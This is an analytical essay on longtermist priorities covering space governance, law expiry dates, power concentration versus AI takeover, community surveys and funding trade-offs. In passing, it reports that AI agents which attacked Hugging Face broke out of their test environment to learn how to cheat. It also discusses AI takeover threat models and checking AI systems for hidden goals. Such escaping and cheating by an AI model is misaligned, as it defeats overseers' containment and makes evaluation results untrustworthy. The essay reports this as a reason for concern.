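Claims to other star systems could become permanent, but resources within our solar system could also decide who holds power. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

Forethought thinks the default rule may be "seizers keepers", where whoever takes resources in space first keeps them forever. One alternative is to divide them equally among everyone alive, but that would leave out people who haven't been born yet and wouldn't settle whether an owner may create beings that suffer. Countries could also leave some star systems untouched, or govern them collectively.

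The race may begin near Earth. In a November 2026 podcast introduced in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. An early lead could also grow, because the first country to arrive could take the best orbits and build with materials it doesn't have to launch from Earth.

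Space lawyers and diplomats could act now. The Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement, refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system contain far more resources than the Moon. Forethought suggests that new laws or treaties should make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Few people would object today, because hardly anyone expects such a clause to matter.

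The weakness of the idea is that a clause governments accept because they don't take it seriously might have little force once trillions of dollars depend on it. Existing US policy is permissive about private companies extracting resources in space, and a country with nearly all the rockets would be hard to restrain. Still, MacAskill expects settlement only a few years after governments realise it is coming, so an existing proposal could have an advantage over one that diplomats have to invent in a hurry.

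### Postponing permanent decisions

When nobody knows the right answer, we can avoid making any answer permanent. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

Legislators could apply this idea by adding a reauthorisation clause, which ends a law on a certain date unless they vote to renew it. A ban on claiming space resources could also take effect after an event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. If AI speeds up history, calendar dates may be a poor measure of time. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would do 2,000 years of human thinking before a 20-year law expired. Forethought therefore suggests that some laws could expire after a set amount of computation instead.

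Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that temporary terms can work. It began under interim agreements. After five years its members started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. The promise of a later renegotiation helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is good evidence that temporary terms make it easier to reach agreement, though the members had much less at stake than they would in a project to build superintelligence.

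A delay has a lasting effect only if people make a better decision later, and they might not. Whoever has the most power when a law expires will have the most influence over what replaces it. If every constitutional rule had to be renewed, a president could remove his own term limits by blocking the renewal vote. Expiry dates therefore make more sense for grants of power and claims to property than for limits on power.

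#### A period of reflection

Slower AI development would postpone many of these decisions. A more ambitious proposal is a "long reflection", a period of low existential risk in which people have time to work out what to do with most of the universe before anyone uses it. Another is a "grand bargain" that divides the universe's resources between people with different values.

MacAskill treats both as possible examples of "viatopia", a state of society from which people can find their way to a near-best future, whatever that may be. He thinks such a society would probably have little existential risk, many competing moral views, many open options, and careful ways of making major decisions. He also thinks committing to one vision of the ideal future now would be a great mistake. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) says that almost nobody has set out a positive vision of what should follow superintelligence.

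It would be difficult to keep everyone from acting while the reflection goes on. A group that launched probes early could claim galaxies while everyone else was still discussing what to do with them. Someone would need the power to stop every such launch, but that might also give them the power to end the reflection and impose their own answer. A balance of power between several countries would be less dangerous, but each would have to trust the others to wait.

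### Is trajectory work a bid for power?

In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values", a view he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own. He added that powerful people mostly compete for power today, while very few try to control the distant future. Efforts that change who has power only later might therefore face less competition.

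This is a serious objection to promoting a particular set of values. If a small group of longtermists trained AI to share their moral views, people with other views would have good reason to object, even if the group meant well. The objection is weaker against stopping coups, which protects many groups from being ruled by one. But spreading power isn't neutral either, since a government that believes in one-party rule would see it as an attack.

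Some of the theory behind trajectory work even seems to favour concentrated power. In the earlier toy model, the average future was worth about 3% when the five scores were independent and 17% when all five were equal, as they might be under a single ruler. Even if the ruler's score were capped at 80%, the average would still be 5.5%.

Forethought accepts that one decision-maker could be better for this reason, but the advantage depends on how good the ruler is likely to be. It disappears if the maximum score falls below about 72%, and people willing to seize sole power may well be worse than that. The model also leaves out the trade and criticism that could improve a shared future.

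MacAskill gives several reasons for longtermists to cooperate with others rather than seek power for their own values. People who try to benefit everyone meet less resistance than people who try to take a larger share. If longtermists didn't know whose values would win, they would want power to be shared. They should also doubt that they would use power as well as they expect. He also thinks there is most to gain in worlds where people with different values can persuade each other or trade, so preserving many views matters more than making one win.

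He doesn't conclude that seeking influence is always wrong. Abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage, for example, spent decades building influence. He favours ways of gaining influence that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public.

#### What could rival states agree on?

Rival governments may agree on avoiding disaster but not on which values should shape the future, so a deal between the United States and China would probably have to divide power without settling whose values are right.

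Forethought thinks each side could see the benefit. A guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is the same share, on average, as an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the guarantee. MacAskill and Davidson propose a related idea, "compromise alignment", in which AI systems follow rules that a broad group of powerful people and countries accept. Suppose one country is six months ahead in AI and its rival fears being overthrown. The rival might threaten to bomb the leading country's data centres. It would have less reason to attack if both countries had negotiated rules that forbid AI from helping to depose a foreign government, and could check that the systems followed them.

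Checking compliance with the deal is the hard part, because each side would have to inspect the other's most secret systems and nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably. The deal could also make existing dictatorships permanent. Forethought suggests that the United States promise to respect China's sovereignty, but also that people develop communication tools that authoritarian governments can't censor. Beijing might see those tools as a violation of that promise. Longtermists may have to choose between reducing the risk of war and keeping political change possible.

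### Comparing the main candidates

In February 2026, MacAskill asked attendees at the Summit on Existential Security where a highly capable person should work. He reported their ranking in the discussion under Hutchinson's post.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 (tie) | AI's effect on reasoning, coordination and decisions |
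| 3 (tie) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade |
| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered, and they chose to take part, so the ranking is weak evidence. Hutchinson also suspects that some of the interest in concentrated power comes from political division in the United States and from how easily people outside the longtermist community accept the danger.

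There are good reasons to put preventing concentrated power first among the levers. The case for it requires few assumptions about what the best future looks like, and many people already want it for their own benefit. Failure would also undo most of the other work, because a dictator could retrain AI systems to share his values, ignore the law on digital beings and cancel any period of reflection.

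Shaping AI values comes close behind, and the two overlap, since an AI that refuses to help with a coup is both a safeguard and an example of good values. Shaping AI values would rank first if AI takeover were much more likely than a human coup, because safeguards against human plotters would do little to improve a future that AI controlled. It would rank lower if competition or retraining removed most differences between AI systems.

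A period of open reflection offers the largest gain but depends on the most conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, a 90% chance of then avoiding a permanent dictatorship, and a 20% chance that the major powers then agree to wait. The chance of such a period is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 14.4%. Removing the risk of dictatorship entirely would raise it only to 16%, while increasing the chance of agreement from 20% to 30% would raise it to 21.6%.

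On these numbers, anyone who cares only about reaching a long reflection should work on the agreement, unless it is far harder to influence than the risk of dictatorship. It probably is, since nobody has a detailed plan for getting the major powers to wait. Preventing a dictatorship would also do good if no reflection followed, because a shared world that never agreed to wait could still be much better than one under a permanent tyrant. For now, the most practical work on reflection is adding expiry dates and conditions to new laws on AI and space, which legislators can do without agreeing on what the future should be.

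## How do longtermists divide their effort, and what would justify a shift?

In the available votes and surveys, most longtermists favour more work to improve futures in which humanity survives, especially by stopping a small group from gaining permanent power. Few seem to want much less work on preventing AI takeover, which probably still gets far more money and staff. The samples are small, and respondents often meant different things by their answers.

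### The forum vote

In the March 2025 debate on the EA Forum, users marked on a scale how far they agreed or disagreed that it is better, "on the margin", to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant asking where the next talented person or funder with no preference of their own would do the most good. *Announcing* explains that work counted as increasing the value of futures only if it did so by means other than preventing extinction. Otherwise, someone who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have looked neutral.

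Voters could explain their votes in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025). Among the 84 commenters with a recorded position, about two-thirds leaned towards better futures and about a third towards preventing extinction. The median position was about a quarter of the way from the middle to full disagreement. These figures leave out people who voted without commenting. They also leave out about two dozen commenters with no recorded position, more of whom argued for extinction work than against it. The margin among all voters may therefore have been narrower.

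Eleven of the 84 moved during the week, six towards better futures and five towards preventing extinction. None seems to have crossed the midpoint. Pascal Costa, for example, had seen little point in prolonging humanity if most lives were full of suffering. He moved from 43% to 7% disagreement after considering that, without humans, no species would be left to think about moral problems.

People on both sides appealed to tractability. Several who favoured reducing extinction risk doubted that anyone could predictably improve the far future, and one of them thought better futures were the more important goal but much harder to reach. Another commenter voted the other way because she had seen few projects that would reduce extinction risk both now and over the long term.

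These people's votes are weak evidence of what they would fund. Cotton-Barratt argued that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention, but he placed himself 86% of the way towards better futures because he thinks AI would usually survive a takeover. William Kiely wanted to count a takeover that killed all humans as extinction, so he ignored the official definition and voted fairly strongly the other way. A supporter of an AI moratorium voted 93% of the way towards better futures, mainly because they hoped a moratorium would prevent intense suffering.

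jackva thought that holding the debate in public might do harm. Arguing over whether to trade extinction against other losses could make longtermists look out of touch and cost them allies, when wider support for work on existential risk would help with both goals.

### What leaders in the field want

The organisers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas. The 59 who agreed to share their answers used a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

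| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Human takeover using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

On human takeover, 43 of the 59 people answered "more" or "much more". The average for misaligned AI was −0.14, which is close to neutral. The average would be the same if eight more people answered "less" than "more" and everyone else wanted no change.

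These answers are about changes from the present split, so they don't show which area people think should get the most. Suppose misaligned AI now gets 97% of the resources and human takeover gets 3%. Someone who thought the right split was 80 to 20 would ask for less work on misaligned AI, even though they would still give it four times as much as human takeover.

Attendees also chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Some respondents said they had answered mainly based on which fields were neglected. One thought AI-enabled bioterrorism needed less of the community's attention because national security agencies would probably deal with it, but saw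 those agencies as a possible source of authoritarian rule.

One critic complained of an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people who broadly shared an outlook and given them memos by prominent members of the community, several of which promoted work on human takeover. They then reported the answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. But the guest list is still a problem, and another critic said that inviting the strongest opponents of the consensus mattered more than having a few people from every camp.

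The question was also ambiguous about whether the total budget was fixed. Someone who assumed it was had to take resources from one area to give them to another, while someone who hoped for a bigger budget could answer "more" for every area. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine both kinds of answer.

MacAskill's separate poll at the same meeting ranked concentrated human power immediately above misaligned AI. It adds little independent evidence because it drew on the same community. A ranking also doesn't show how far the first area was ahead of the second.

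### Money and staff

Budgets and headcounts are hard to divide between these goals because one team can serve several of them. For example, researchers who test AI systems for hidden goals may also find hidden loyalties to a company's executives. In May 2026, MacAskill guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to AI-enabled concentration of human power. He gave no supporting budgets or staff numbers. Even fewer people work specifically on near-best futures, around ten by one estimate.

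If MacAskill is right, moving a small share of AI safety's resources to work on concentrated power would double that work. A tenth would be enough if the ratio is 10 to 1, and a hundredth if it is 100 to 1.

Whether the present ratio is a mistake depends on how fast returns diminish. If each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem, as MacAskill assumes elsewhere, the best split gives each problem resources in proportion to its size multiplied by the share of it that a doubling solves. A ratio of 100 to 1 is then right only if this product is 100 times as large for AI safety. Few people at the summit seem to believe that, which supports MacAskill's view that some of the recent shift corrects an imbalance. That correction could be justified even if neither danger had become more or less likely.

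Many other people may be working on a problem that longtermists neglect. In Tremlett's thread, one participant noted that nearly every political movement tries to steer society in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are preparing for a time when AGI is commonplace. Courts, journalists and democracy campaigners do resist the concentration of power, so MacAskill's ratio probably overstates the gap. It is probably largest for AI-specific problems, such as who can give orders to a military AI.

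In January 2026, a user replying to *Propose a debate topic* suggested debating whether the effective altruism community had spent too little on concentrated power and too much on AI control. Nobody there offered figures to support the idea.

### Why priorities moved

Hutchinson's May 2026 post gives three reasons, based on changes in the world, for moving some effort from AI takeover to human power.

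**Alignment looks more promising.** Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI would not be able to understand human goals at all. Current models can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. More people also work on alignment now, so each additional person may achieve less.

The first part of this reason has weakened since she wrote. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could follow complicated instructions, but they broke out of their test environment to learn how to cheat, so an AI can understand what people want without doing it. The point about additional researchers still holds, although AI tools may offset it by letting each researcher test far more ideas.

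AI progress has been continuous and fairly fast. This speed lets ambitious people plan a seizure of power before governments adapt, but it also leaves alignment researchers with less time than slow progress would. It is a reason to worry more about concentrated power than people did when they expected a sudden jump, but not clearly a reason to worry less about AI takeover.

**US governance is worse than people expected at this stage.** The federal government's hostility to AI safety laws makes both kinds of takeover more likely, so only its weaker respect for the separation of powers favours work on human power in particular. Hutchinson was less convinced that the people running AI companies are more power-seeking than longtermists should have expected.

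She also lists influences that could explain the shift without justifying it. OpenAI and DeepMind once talked mainly about keeping the world safe, and the upheaval on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power by some of the company's leaders much more vivid. Americans have become more divided, which makes protecting democracy feel urgent. As AI safety has attracted people who don't share longtermist values, its supporters have had an incentive to emphasise a danger that newcomers find easier to believe than extinction.

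These influences are sometimes relevant. The events at OpenAI taught something to people who hadn't expected AI executives to compete for power, but only made those who had expected it more alarmed. A broad coalition may make dictatorship easier to prevent, even though it doesn't make dictatorship more likely. It also makes the work less neglected, so overall it could strengthen or weaken the case for spending the next dollar there.

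Hutchinson concluded that she would give non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before. She still worried that she was partly following the general mood, and that the effects of most attempts to influence the far future fade over time. But she thought she might have been too quick to assume that preventing extinction was certain to have lasting effects and that nothing else would.

### How much time is left?

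People who expect powerful AI soon have a stronger reason to support fields that can use more resources immediately. In the summit survey, respondents who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

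The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. A new research field that produces nothing useful until the end of 2030 would then have about a 75% chance of being in time. The delay would reduce the field's expected value by a quarter, which is small compared with a tenfold difference in neglect. The reduction would be much larger for someone who expected AGI in 2028.

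A contributor to *Propose a debate topic* argued that longtermists have done too little to prepare for longer AI timelines. Even if their median date for AI's arrival is right, there is a 50% chance that it arrives later, and some projects would help only in that case. He called the present emphasis on early arrival a full-on bet rather than a hedge. One reason to keep much of that emphasis is that people will have more time to prepare if AI arrives late. But some preparation, such as negotiating a treaty or training future leaders of institutions, takes many years and has to begin before anyone knows how much time is left.

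Robi Rahman argued that dangerous technologies are most likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them, so humanity should first concentrate on surviving and improve the future later. This argument works well for a pandemic, since survivors would still be free to change their institutions. It works less well for AI, as Rahman acknowledged, because superintelligence could lock in who holds power during the same period in which it might kill everyone.

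Colbourn thought many voters would change their minds if they agreed with him that, without further action, extinction within five years was more likely than not. They might, but a high risk alone is not enough to decide the question, because it lowers the chance that any long-term project succeeds and doesn't determine how much of the risk the next grant would remove.

### Giving special weight to people alive now

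People in this debate count future people differently, and the differences can reverse the ranking of priorities. On the narrowest view, only people alive now matter. Improving the far future is then worthless, but preventing a catastrophe that would kill billions is still very valuable. Extinction work matters on this view because of the deaths it would prevent, so a pandemic that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone.

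The person-affecting view that Bostrom considered is slightly broader, because it also counts people who will exist anyway. Michael St Jules used this kind of reasoning to favour improving the future. He argued that preventing extinction helps the billions who would otherwise die, whereas improving the future could help an astronomical number of beings if humanity survives. But any large change in history also changes who is born, so supporters of this view have to explain how an action can benefit people who would not have existed without it.

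In Tremlett's thread, a commenter called Tax Geek took a similar view. Tax Geek didn't care whether humanity ended in 500 or 600 years, and would not see extinction through falling birth rates as a great moral catastrophe, but thought preventing nuclear war was clearly worthwhile. David Mathers replied that people can value additional happy lives without believing that their value adds up indefinitely. He also noted that most people alive today probably want humanity, or at least their family or culture, to continue. Even on the narrowest view, satisfying that wish is some reason to prevent extinction, though not an astronomically strong one.

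### One funder, two sets of beliefs

Suppose a funder could spend $100 million to remove 0.1% of the risk of AI takeover, 0.5% of the risk of an engineered pathogen that kills everyone, or 1% of the risk of a permanent dictatorship. These figures are illustrative. The figure for dictatorship is highest because the fewest people work on preventing one.

Under the first set of beliefs, AI takeover has a 20% chance and would destroy all future value. Dictatorship has a 5% chance, but most regimes would fade, so it would destroy only 10% of future value on average. Under the second set, alignment is going well and takeover has a 5% chance. Dictatorship has a 10% chance, and AI would make it last, so the average loss is 80%. Under both sets, the pathogen has a 1% chance and would destroy all future value.

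Multiplying each chance by the loss gives the expected loss, in percentage points of the future's value. Multiplying the expected loss by the share of the danger the grant removes gives the gain from the grant.

| Danger | Expected loss, first beliefs | Gain from $100 million | Expected loss, second beliefs | Gain from $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Engineered pathogen | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
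| Permanent dictatorship | 0.5 | 0.005 | 8 | 0.08 |

With the first beliefs, the money should go to preventing AI takeover, which gains four times as much as either alternative. With the second, it should go to preventing dictatorship, which gains 16 times as much. The chance of human extinction from AI doesn't appear in the table. The answer changes because the two sets of beliefs differ on the chance of takeover, how long a dictatorship would last, and how much value it would destroy.

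The second result could still be wrong if work on concentrated power is much less tractable than it seems. If $100 million removed less than about 0.06% of the danger, instead of 1%, the other two goals would rank higher. The 80% loss is also open to dispute. In a comment on *Announcing*, Greenblatt ranked a future under a human dictator above one in which humans die out and other primates eventually build a civilisation, and ranked a misaligned AI takeover lowest. Someone who agreed might think a dictatorship would destroy much less than 80% of the future's value.

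A funder who found both sets of beliefs equally plausible could average the gains, which gives 0.0425 points for preventing dictatorship and 0.0125 for preventing takeover. But if each further $100 million spent on preventing dictatorship achieved half as much as the last, the third $100 million would gain only about 0.011 points, and preventing takeover would become the better choice. A large funder should therefore support both. A small donor can't use up the best opportunities, so a contributor to *Propose a debate topic* argued that individuals do the most good by giving everything to one cause. Others replied that people unsure which moral view is right might reasonably give each view a share of the budget.

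If the second funder counted only the deaths of people alive now, it would switch to biodefence. This assumes that a takeover would kill half of them on average, as Greenblatt guessed, and that a dictatorship would kill 2%. The grant would then prevent the deaths of 0.005% of people if spent on biodefence, 0.0025% if spent on preventing AI takeover and 0.002% if spent on preventing dictatorship. This comparison leaves out the suffering of people who would live under the dictator. The first funder would still choose to work on AI takeover, where its grant would prevent the deaths of 0.01% of people.

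Some projects are good choices under both sets of beliefs. A post collected in *Existential Choices Debate Week* argues that work with mixed purposes seems to offer more leverage over the future than work that only improves its quality. Suppose $100 million spent on independent evaluation would remove 0.08% of the danger from takeover and 0.8% of the danger from dictatorship. This spending would gain 0.02 points under the first beliefs, matching the best choice in the table, and 0.068 under the second, not far below the best. A funder who can find such a project has less need to decide which beliefs are right.

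### Moving specialists and directing newcomers

Both the forum vote and MacAskill's poll set aside personal fit. The vote was about a talented person with no preference between areas, and the poll was about someone who could work productively on anything. The results are therefore more useful to someone choosing a first career than to someone who has spent ten years on alignment or vaccines.

A specialist who changes fields loses time and skill. Suppose an alignment researcher expects six more years of useful work, would need two years to retrain, and would then be 75% as productive as before. Moving would leave the equivalent of three productive years instead of six, so to justify the move, work in the new field would have to be at least twice as valuable. If only three useful years remain, moving leaves the equivalent of nine months, and the new work would have to be at least four times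 as valuable. Short timelines are therefore a reason for specialists to stay where they are, even if they think their field gets too large a share of effort.

Some specialists can switch to a different problem without giving up their skills. A researcher who looks for hidden goals in AI systems could look for hidden loyalties, and a security engineer who protects a model from thieves could also limit what the company's own executives can do with it. They could move much sooner because they would lose little.

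Newcomers need training whichever field they enter, so directing them towards neglected areas is usually the easiest way to change the balance between fields. If 1,000 people worked on AI safety and 20 on concentrated power, sending 20 of the next 100 newcomers to the smaller field would double it while AI safety kept growing. Sending all 100 would probably fail, since 20 people couldn't train them. According to memos by summit attendees, the AI safety field is already shorter of talented people than of money. One attendee thought it more important to recruit experienced people than more juniors, because experienced people can start organisations and bring in others from their networks. For a small field to grow quickly, a few specialists may therefore need to move into it first.
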